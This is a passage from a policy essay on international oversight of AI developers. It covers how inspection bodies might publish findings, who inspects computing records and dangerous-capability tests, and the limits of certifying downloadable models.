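If any one of the three members may publish alone, all three would have to suppress the evidence to keep it hidden, and the chance of that falls to under 3%. But that rule also makes false accusations more likely. If each member has a 10% chance of inventing a violation, there is a 27% chance that at least one does. Letting each member publish alone would therefore work only if the others could recheck the evidence. They could feasibly recheck a record of chip use, but a secret method of breaking codes is much harder to recheck because nobody wants to share it.

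Who inspects a developer could depend on how sensitive the information is. Records of computing use reveal relatively little, so a neutral body could inspect them in every country. Tests of the most dangerous abilities might have to stay with the home government for now. Rivals would have good evidence of how much computing a developer used, but they would still have to trust assurances about what it built.

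### Developers and models outside the system

None of the three arrangements covers a developer that refuses to join or whose government refuses. Members could try to deny it chips or customers. A proposal in Tech Policy Press relies on the companies that distribute models. A neutral body would set standards on cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them, including Chinese models that anyone can download. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face could then host a foreign model only if it had passed. But the proposal has these hosts check for American safety certifications, so the Chinese government would soon question whether the body was neutral.

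Downloadable models are in one respect the easiest for a distrustful foreign government to check, because it can test them on its own computers without permission and without revealing what it is looking for. But the government would learn little from these tests about how the developer trained the models, and nothing about more capable models the developer has not released.

Inspectors may also find a danger in a downloadable model too late to do anything about it. Hosting sites can take the model down, but they cannot recall the copies that people have already saved. Users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and certifying the original does not show how an altered copy will behave. An overseer can insist on testing the model before publication only if the developer belongs to the oversight system.
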